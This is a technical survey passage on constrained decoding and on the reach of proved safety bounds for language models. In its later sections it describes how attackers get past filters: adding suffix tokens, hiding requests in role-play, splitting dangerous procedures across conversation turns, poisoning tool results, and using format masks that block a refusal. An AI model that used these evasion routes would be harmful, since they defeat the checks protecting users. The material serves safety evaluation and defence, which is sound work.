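Park and colleagues use the name grammar-aligned decoding for the task of sampling from the conditional distribution of a grammar. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts out as ordinary masking and improves with every response it generates:

1. Give every prefix that has a valid completion a provisional success probability of 1, and every other prefix 0.
2. Sample a response, using the exact rule with these provisional values.
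3. Work backwards through the response. Replace the value of each prefix with the average of its children's values, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities.
4. Repeat with the new values.

In the two-token model, the first response is probably AX. This response shows that only 1 per cent of the probability after A is valid, so the algorithm lowers the value of A from 1 to 0.01. The weights for the next response are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B, so the decoder samples B with probability 0.92. Once it has sampled B as well, both values are exact.

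Every response satisfies the grammar from the start, and the provisional values never fall below the true ones. Park and colleagues prove that the provisional values converge to the true ones if the unaltered model stops with probability 1. The proof doesn't give a rate of convergence, which can be very slow. On some of the 36 problems they gave to Mistral-7B, the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that convergence can be this slow because the algorithm in effect samples without replacement. If most continuations are invalid, the number of invalid ones it has to find grows exponentially with length, and it needs about as much computation as rejection sampling.

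*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes an approximation that takes less computation. It learns a correction for each grammar from 1,000 unconstrained responses. The correction depends on the parser's state instead of the whole prefix, so two prefixes with the same state get the same correction, even if the model would continue them very differently.

### Weighting masked responses

Using the formula for masking, a decoder can also correct for its effect by generating several masked responses, giving each the weight Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ, and choosing one with probability proportional to its weight. This moves the result towards the conditional distribution, but the match is exact only in the limit of many responses. In the two-token model, ten masked responses contain on average nine copies of AX, each with weight 0.01, and one BX, with weight 0.9. The decoder would choose BX from such a batch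 with probability 0.91. But 35 per cent of batches contain no BX, and the decoder then has to return AX.

Computing Z requires checking every token in the vocabulary, which is slow if the rule is an arbitrary program. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid this by checking only the tokens that they draw:

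1. Draw a token from the unaltered next-token distribution. If it breaks the rule, remove it and draw again from the rest, until a token passes. Use this token in the response.
2. Continue in the same way until a second token passes, which may be the same one. This token serves only for the estimate.
3. Estimate Z as (1 − r)/(n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

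The chosen token follows the masked distribution exactly, and the estimate is right on average. After A in the two-token model, the procedure returns 0.005 with probability 0.99, 0.5 with probability 0.0099, and 1 with probability 0.0001. Their expected value is 0.01, the true share. Sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising unfinished responses and drops the others, then uses the estimates as weights.

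The procedure checks only two or three tokens in most steps. It was about 50 times faster than checking the whole vocabulary on a task with text patterns. It is faster for better models because they give less probability to tokens that break the rule.

### Training a better starting point

Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection. Training alone isn't enough, for two reasons. Fine-tuning never brings a softmax probability to exactly zero, so a trained model can always violate the constraint. Even a model that could give tokens probability zero couldn't match the conditional distribution in general, unless P = NP.

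The proof of the second point uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that quickly checks the solution and accepts only correct ones. Under the conditional distribution, a puzzle has positive probability if and only if it has a solution. A model that generated this distribution token by token, with a fast computation at each step, would therefore quickly reveal whether a given puzzle is solvable. This is a worst case, and a good approximation may still exist for a particular rule.

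Their method, GUARD, trains a proposal model to approximate the conditional distribution and then samples from the proposal until a response passes. Every output satisfies the rule. The theorem behind it splits the proposal's error into two parts:

KL(ideal, proposal) = KL(ideal, output) + ln(1 / acceptance rate).

The divergence between the ideal distribution and the proposal limits both how far the output can be from the ideal and how many responses must be sampled, on average, before one passes. If the proposal is within 1 nat of the ideal distribution, at least 37 per cent of its responses pass, and the output is also within 1 nat of the ideal.

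Suppose that training changes the two-token model so that it writes A and B with probability 0.5 each, but doesn't change the second step. The model then produces AX with probability 0.005 and BX with probability 0.45, so it needs 2.2 tries on average to produce one of them, instead of 10. The accepted output is BX 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 90.9 per cent under the conditional distribution. The proposal's error of 0.90 nats is the sum of 0.12 nats of distortion in the accepted output and 0.79 nats from the acceptance probability of 0.455 (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding).

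The experiments required the text to contain certain strings, or a story with a sad opening to end happily. Prompting the model to follow the constraint made its responses more likely to be accepted, but the accepted texts were less varied than texts from the ideal distribution. Kim and colleagues got the best results by starting the training with prompted responses.

### Rules that only a learned scorer can check

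For properties such as toxicity, the checker is a neural network that scores finished text, and no parser can identify which prefixes have acceptable completions. The exact rule still applies, and the success probability is the probability that the finished response is acceptable. Two recent methods estimate this probability in different ways.

Ahmed and colleagues simulate one continuation for each of the most probable next tokens. Near that simulated text, they replace the language model with a simpler one in which the tokens are independent, and the scorer with a linear approximation. They can then compute the average score over all nearby texts in a single calculation, and they use this average to reweight the next-token distribution. They report that more than 95 per cent of responses satisfied the constraint in tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, without a loss of fluency. The method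 has no bound on the error of either approximation, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular response satisfies the constraint.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler filter. The value of a prefix is the probability that the unaltered model will complete it safely. At each step, the decoder removes every token that would lead to a value below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

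In the two-token model, call a response safe if it doesn't contain X. The prefix A has value 0.99 and B has value 0.1. With c = 0.5, the filter removes B at the first step and X at the second, so the response is always AY. With c = 0.05, it keeps B and removes only X, as a mask would.

If the values were exact, every finished response would be safe at any positive threshold, because safe responses have value 1 and unsafe ones have value 0, which the filter blocks. The decoder would also always have an allowed token to choose, provided the prompt's value was at least the threshold c. This is because a prefix's value is the average of its children's values, so at least one child has a value as high as its parent's.

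The paper's main theorem concerns unnecessary interventions, where the filter would block a response that the unaltered model would have completed safely. With exact values, the share of safe responses affected is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p,

where p is the unaltered model's probability of a safe response to a prompt, and the average is over the prompts of safe responses. If p is 0.95 for every prompt and c is 0.3, at most 2.3 per cent of safe responses are affected. If p and c are both 0.5, the bound is 1 and therefore vacuous.

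The proof uses the ratio (1 − V)/V, scaled to start at 1, where V is the value of the text so far. Among safe responses this ratio stays at 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches L is at most 1/L. The anytime-valid limits on violation probabilities use the same fact.

In practice, a small network estimates the values from the model's internal vectors, so the theorem no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee by choosing the threshold on held-out safe responses, so that the filter affects at most a chosen share α of them. This guarantee holds even if the scorer is inaccurate, but only on average over prompts like the held-out ones. It also doesn't limit how many harmful responses get through. For example, a scorer that gave every prefix the same high score would never block anything, so it would meet any limit α without making any response safer.

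They also tested how the filter copes with noise in the scores:

| Dataset | Harmless without a filter | With the filter | With the filter and strong noise | Limit α on unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 65% |

The filter was fairly robust to errors in the scores because an error matters only if it moves a score across the threshold. But harmful responses remained, and the limits in this test allowed the filter to affect between 45 and 85 per cent of safe responses. If none of the candidate tokens the decoder draws passes, it still uses the one with the highest score. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the scorer's training data and judged the final responses, so the test can't reveal mistakes that the scorer learned from that model.

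### Effects on the quality of answers

Masking can improve answers as well as distort them, because a response in the wrong format often fails the task completely. Lipkin and colleagues measured both effects on Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show methods that aim at the conditional distribution:

| Task | What the score measures | No constraint | Masked distribution | Ten drafts, checked at the end | Five weighted responses |
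|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Returns the right result | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Goals for a planning program | Matches the correct goal | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Molecules | Similarity to known drugs | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| JSON | Valid output | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Text patterns | Valid output | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Masking beat unconstrained sampling on every task. Adding weighting improved results clearly on planning goals and JSON, slightly on database queries, and not at all on the other two tasks. The last two rows measure only whether the output is valid, not the quality of its content. In the planning task, the checker also simulated a correct plan and compared the resulting state with the goal the model was writing, so it tested content as well as format. Weighting was slower, taking 5.3 seconds per database query compared with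 1.1 for masking alone.

Other results are mixed. In Park and colleagues' tests, ASAp produced correct programs 38 per cent more often than masking on one family of problems and 73 per cent less often on another. On one problem, ASAp was right in 1,588 of 2,000 samples and masking in 12. On another, ASAp was right in 69 samples and masking in 363.

In *GrammarRL* (2026), masked greedy decoding scored 0.339 on a task called Gloss, and neither weighting nor reranking ten samples meaningfully improved on that. Sequential Monte Carlo with additional content checks did worse, at 0.236. Training a 1-billion-parameter model with its grammar in place raised the score of a single greedy response to about 0.55. The choice of format also matters, as Cao and colleagues found when they let a model write JSON fields in any order.

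One reason for the mixed results is that the conditional distribution isn't always what the user wants. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and "No" 40 per cent. After "Yes" it usually goes on to explain, stopping immediately only 10 per cent of the time, but after "No" it stops immediately 90 per cent of the time. If a constraint permits only a one-word answer, masking gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, the same as without the constraint. The conditional distribution gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14, because it counts only the responses in which the model would have stopped after one word.

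### What full compliance reveals about a model

When a mask makes every response satisfy a rule, the 100 per cent compliance rate is a property of the decoder and doesn't show how often the model would comply without the mask. A model that would write valid JSON in 999 of 1,000 responses gets the same rate as one that would do so once in ten million. Masking can also make a model that would refuse a dangerous request with probability 0.999 appear willing to help. If the required format has a field for a list of steps and no way to express a refusal, the mask blocks the refusal and the model has to fill in the list.

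The frequencies of the valid responses can also mislead. Without the mask, the two-token model produces BX ten times as often as AX. With the mask, it produces AX nine times out of ten, so someone who sampled only the masked model might conclude that the unmasked model is also more likely to produce AX than BX.

The shares of probability that the mask keeps, Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₙ, can be used to estimate the probability that the unaltered model satisfies the rule. Their product, averaged over masked responses, equals this probability, provided the mask removes only tokens with no valid completion and every run finishes. In the example, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099. An engine that masks the whole vocabulary can compute each share with almost no extra computation, so a developer could record the products and report their average next to the compliance rate. As with importance sampling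 in general, an estimate from a small number of long responses will usually be too low.

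## Which deployed behaviour a proved bound covers

A bound on sampled text holds for a particular combination of weights, prompts, decoder settings, length cap and oracle. A running service rarely keeps all of these fixed. Users write new prompts, operators change the temperature, and a conversation can go on for dozens of turns.

### From one prompt to many

BEAVER, the tree-search verifier, bounds the violation probability for one prompt. Changing a single word of the prompt changes every next-token distribution after it, so the bound doesn't carry over to the new prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method to a whole distribution of prompts:

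1. Define the distribution. The adversarial system prompts present each request as legitimate and add random extra instructions, such as an order not to refuse. For the privacy task, 50 requests with 200 system prompts each give 10,000 prompts.
2. Draw 300 prompts at random before verifying any of them.
3. Run BEAVER on each one and count the risky prompts, those with a proven violation probability above 0.1.
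4. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the distribution.

The bounds for each prompt are sound, but the step from 300 prompts to the whole distribution holds only with a stated confidence. These are the 95 per cent intervals:

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 to 56.8% | 29.0 to 40.0% | 13.8 to 22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6 to 54.1% | 33.4 to 44.8% | 90.3 to 96.1% |
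| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 to 59.7% | 34.4 to 45.8% | 83.0 to 90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5 to 58.1% | 27.1 to 37.9% | 25.8 to 36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5 to 56.1% | 45.9 to 57.4% | 89.5 to 95.6% |

For each model, at least 42 per cent of the privacy prompts are risky. The paper's results support only 27 per cent for insecure code and 14 per cent for toxicity, although its introduction gives at least 42 per cent for all three tasks.

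Because undecided prompts count as not risky, the lower ends of the intervals also hold for the true share of risky prompts, but the upper ends don't. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, BEAVER proved 54 prompts risky and left 104 undecided. If all the undecided prompts were risky, the upper limit would be about 58 per cent instead of 23.

Every prompt in these distributions contains an adversarial system prompt, so the figures don't estimate what ordinary users would see. To apply a result to real use, a developer has to know how real prompts differ from the tested ones. If no prompt is more than w times as likely in real use as in the tested distribution, the share of risky prompts in real use is at most w times the share in the tested distribution. No finite w works if users can write prompts that the tested distribution never produces.

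### Harmful prompts with added text

Attackers often take a harmful request and add tokens that make a model or a safety filter treat it as harmless. Erase-and-check, a method from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, guarantees that a filter still catches such prompts when the attacker adds at most d tokens at the end:

1. Run the filter on the prompt.
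2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version.

If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of these versions is the original harmful request. A filter that flags the original therefore catches every such attack, including attacks not yet invented. The share of harmful prompts with this guarantee equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which was 92 per cent for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100 per cent for a smaller trained classifier.

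The number of prompt versions the filter must check depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 60-token prompt and d = 20, the filter runs 21 times if the added text comes at the end, 1,011 times if it is one block anywhere in the prompt, and about 8 × 10^15 times if the added tokens can be scattered. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) criticizes the method for requiring exponential computation, but this is true only for scattered tokens.

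More versions also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags each version of a safe prompt with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the prompt triggers a false alarm 2 per cent of the time with 21 versions and 64 per cent with 1,011. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, Kumar and colleagues found that the filter correctly labelled 97 per cent of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98 per cent using the classifier.

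The guarantee covers the label on the prompt, not the model's response. It also doesn't apply to attacks that rewrite the request instead of adding to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports this failure for attacks that hide the request in a role-play, where no erased version of the prompt is plainly harmful.

Randomised smoothing can limit the effect of replaced tokens. Suppose a detector reads many copies of a prompt, each with a random 90 per cent of its tokens masked, and flags 95 per cent of them. If an attacker replaces five tokens, all five are masked in 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the copies, so those copies are unchanged. The share of flagged copies can therefore fall by at most 41 points, to 54 per cent, and a majority vote still labels the prompt harmful. With six replaced tokens, this argument no longer guarantees a majority.

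*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter bounds of this kind. They certify a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens, and one based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 when the changes are limited to a section added at the end.

Certifying many more tokens isn't always desirable, because added text can change what a request means. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 tokens are enough to add an instruction to refuse the request and explain its dangers. Erase-and-check would still label that prompt harmful.

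### Violations that the oracle misses

Every bound on a violation probability counts the responses that the oracle labels as violations. Suppose the oracle misses a share m of the true violations. The labelled violations then have at least 1 − m times the probability of the true ones, so

true violation probability ≤ (upper bound on labelled violations) / (1 − m).

If the proved bound is 0.01, the bound on true violations becomes:

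| Share of violations missed | Bound on true violations |
|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 0.011 |
| 50 per cent | 0.02 |
| 90 per cent | 0.1 |
| 99 per cent | 1 (vacuous) |

False alarms weaken lower bounds in the same way. If the oracle wrongly flags at most a share f of harmless responses, a lower bound v on the rate of labelled violations implies a lower bound of (v − f)/(1 − f) on the rate of true violations. With v = 0.1 and f = 0.02, that is about 0.082.

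The share m must hold for the responses that this model gives to this prompt under this decoder, so a benchmark figure may not apply. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's responses are violations and the oracle misses a fifth of them, so that it flags 4 per cent of responses and misses 1 per cent. If the service discards every flagged response and samples again, the probability of a labelled violation falls to zero, but 0.01/0.96, or about 1 per cent, of the served responses are still violations. The formula with m = 0.2 would give a bound of zero, which is false because the oracle misses all the violations that remain.

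If m is unknown, a bound on labelled violations doesn't limit true violations. Even if the proved bound is zero, every response could be a violation that the oracle doesn't recognise. The bound still holds for the labels, which may be enough if the labels define the rule, as with a fixed list of email addresses.

People can estimate how often the oracle accepts violations by reading a random sample of accepted responses. If a sample of 300 contains no violations, at most 1 per cent of accepted responses are violations, at 95 per cent confidence. The bound on the true violation rate is then about 0.01 plus the proved bound. Lowering the proved bound from 0.001 to 0.000001 hardly changes this total, so reading more responses would help more than better verification.

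In erase-and-check, the Llama 2 filter missed 8 per cent of harmful prompts, and the guarantee does not cover those prompts even if the attacker adds nothing. The other filter, a trained classifier, missed none, but its training examples came from the same collection as the test prompts, so it may do worse on requests written in another style.

The result also depends on the cut-off for a violation. In an earlier experiment with 318 toxic prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the classifier score at which text counts as toxic. For Llama-3.1-8B, BEAVER proved 201 prompts risky with a cut-off of 0.8 and 243 with a cut-off of 0.4.

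### Decoder settings and rounding

A bound proved for temperature 1 may not hold at lower temperatures. Suppose a forbidden token has probability 0.09 and 91 harmless tokens have probability 0.01 each. At temperature 1 the violation probability is 0.09, below BEAVER's limit of 0.1 for a safe prompt. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 0.47. Greedy decoding always chooses the forbidden token because it is the most probable.

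In the tests with Qwen3-4B, less random decoding mostly reduced the risk. Wadhwa and colleagues proved 52 of 300 toxicity prompts risky at temperature 1, 45 at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, and 31 under greedy decoding. A developer can avoid guessing how decoding affects the risk by verifying the exact decoder the service uses.

Even with fixed settings, a server can return slightly different probabilities for the same request. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Variation in the server's probabilities changed BEAVER's verdicts on a few prompts between identical runs.

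If rounding changes every logit by at most η, each next-token probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2η), and the probability of an n-token response by at most e^(2ηn). With η = 0.001, this factor is 1.07 for 32 tokens and 2.7 for 500, so a proved probability bound of 0.01 on a 500-token response becomes 0.027. Greedy decoding has no such limit, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two almost tied tokens and lead to a completely different response.

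Constrained decoding is much less sensitive to rounding, because small errors in the network's output can't bring a masked token back.

### Published weights

Masks, prompt filters and VALID run outside the network, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. (VALID rejects responses that are too unlikely under a small guide model.) Wadhwa and colleagues give this as a reason to verify the model's own distribution.

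Their bounds still hold if someone removes the filters but keeps the same weights, prompt distribution and temperature. Fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights to save memory changes the weights, so the bounds no longer cover it. A bound for responses that start from the prompt alone also doesn't cover responses whose first words are written by the person running the model.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish the proven share of risky prompts for each oracle and prompt distribution, so that others can recompute it. Recomputing it requires access to next-token distributions, so customers who use a model through a company's server usually can't check the figure.

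### Many requests

The probability of at least one violation grows with the number of requests, as it does with the number of tokens. If each of m requests independently leads to a violation with probability p, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is about 0.63 when m is a million and p is one in a million. If p is instead an upper bound on each request's probability of a violation, whatever happened in earlier requests, the formula gives an upper bound on the probability of at least one violation.

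Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. It handles about 315 million requests a year, so they recommend limiting the probability of an off-topic response to roughly 10^(−9) per request. A limit of 3.2 × 10^(−9) would allow one such response a year on average, but the chance of at least one in a given year would be 63 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 1.6 × 10^(−10).

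Few methods can prove a limit this low:

- **Sampling** requires about 950 million responses without a violation to support 3.2 × 10^(−9) at 95 per cent confidence. That is three years of the service's traffic.
- **Tree search** leaves far too much probability unresolved. In BEAVER's experiments, the part it discarded to save memory averaged up to 0.024, more than seven million times the limit.
- **VALID** can give bounds far below 10^(−9), but only for one exact response at a time. If each of 1,000 forbidden responses has a bound of 10^(−9), their total could be one in a million, or about 315 violations a year.
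- **A mask** gives exactly zero if a program can check the rule at every step.

Attackers can also repeat a request. A prompt that BEAVER classifies as safe may still lead to a violation with probability 0.1. At that probability, an attacker who sends the prompt 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one violation.

### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

BEAVER can't explore the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model may write before it answers, so Wadhwa and colleagues sample this chain of reasoning and verify only the answer. The bounds on the 32 tokens that follow a sampled chain are sound for that chain, but they don't cover other chains that the model might write.

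The experiment covered two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task. The researchers counted a chain as safe if it ended by deciding to refuse a toxic request, or if the last code it drafted passed the insecure-code detector. They then checked how often BEAVER proved the answer risky anyway:

| Task | Model | Safe chains | Followed by a risky answer |
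|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Toxicity | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Insecure code | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Insecure code | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 164 | 80 (49%) |

In the insecure-code cases the researchers inspected, the draft in the reasoning stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer went on to write that line. The detector passed the draft because it was incomplete, not because the model had planned safe code and then written something else. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would still miss the risk. The chains for each task come from only ten prompts, so the percentages could be quite different for other prompts.

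The verdict often depends on the chain. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten insecure-code prompts and seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

A developer could combine the results to bound the prompt's overall risk, which is the answer's violation probability averaged over all chains. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average estimated from samples, this risk is at most the mean of the 50 proven upper bounds plus 0.17, at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing that margin to 0.01 would take about 15,000 chains.

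### Conversations

In a conversation, the prompt for each response includes everything both sides have written so far. If every response is safe with probability at least 0.99 after any history, the lower bound on the probability that all responses are safe is about 0.82 for 20 responses and 0.37 for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar stages of a conversation and bounding the safety of each group and of the moves between them.

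Such bounds assume that each response is safe or unsafe by itself. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe as a whole even though every exchange passes a check. For example, a user could ask for a dangerous procedure one step at a time. Bounding the probability of an unsafe conversation requires an oracle that reads the entire conversation.

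Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, 2025) estimate the risk of whole conversations by sampling. For each of 68 harmful goals (28 in chemical and biological weapons, 40 in cybercrime), they used language models to write 100 questions that approach the goal indirectly. They linked questions with similar meanings in a graph and defined several methods of randomly choosing a sequence of questions from it. For each goal and method, they sampled 50 sequences and sent them to the model under test. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the responses were catastrophic, and a Clopper–Pearson interval to bound the probability of a catastrophic response.

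These are the median 95 per cent intervals for the cybercrime goals:

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | Linked questions that end close to the goal | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.000 to 0.071 | 0.001 to 0.106 | 0.000 to 0.071 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.028 to 0.205 | 0.195 to 0.467 | 0.195 to 0.467 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.086 to 0.314 | 0.309 to 0.597 | 0.318 to 0.607 |
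| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.721 to 0.935 | 0.543 to 0.813 | 0.543 to 0.813 |

The results depend considerably on how the questions are chosen. The lower bound for Claude Sonnet 4 is seven times as high with linked questions as with random ones, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was most vulnerable to random questions with jailbreak text. A real attacker may do better than any of these methods, so the upper bounds don't cover a determined user.

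Fifty samples can't show that a model is very safe. Even if none of the 50 conversations is catastrophic, the interval extends to 0.071, as it does in two of the cells for Nova Premier. Any mistakes that GPT-4o makes as a judge also affect the limits.

Testing one question at a time gave much smaller estimates. Wang and colleagues compared the lower limits with the share of single questions that led to a catastrophic response. The lower limit exceeded that share by more than 0.05 in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and method for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, and in 95 for Claude Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues call the comparison rough because the two tests use different sets of conversations.

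### Tool results in the prefix

When a model searches the web or runs a program, the result becomes part of the prefix. The model didn't generate this text, so its next-token distributions don't give the text's probability. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole run is the product of the model's next-token probabilities and the probabilities of the tool results.

Suppose that in the two-token model a tool supplies the first token, A or B, and the model writes only the second. If the tool returns B a tenth of the time, the probability of X is still 0.099. An attacker who controls the tool's output, for example by editing a web page that the model reads, can always supply B, which raises the probability to 0.9 without changing the network.

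When a model calls tools, bounds from tree search need either the probabilities of the possible tool results or a worst case over all of them. Since a web page can contain almost anything, the worst case is close to a bound over every possible prompt. Guarantees that hold for every prefix carry over more easily. A mask still blocks invalid output after any tool result, and VALID's bound on each response still holds. The KL budget of anchored decoding, which limits the divergence from a trusted model, holds if that model reads the same tool results. But the budget doesn't stop the model from copying a protected passage that appears in a tool result, just as it doesn't for one in the prompt.

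Sampling from a model that uses tools requires a realistic source of tool results. Angell and colleagues similarly note that extending their estimates to conversations would require modelling how users respond. Developers can run the model in a test environment and count violations, but the resulting bounds hold in deployment only if the real tools return similar results with similar frequencies.

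The oracle may also need information that isn't in the text. A request to delete record 7 from a database can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the record contains at that moment. An oracle that reads only the model's output gives both cases the same label.
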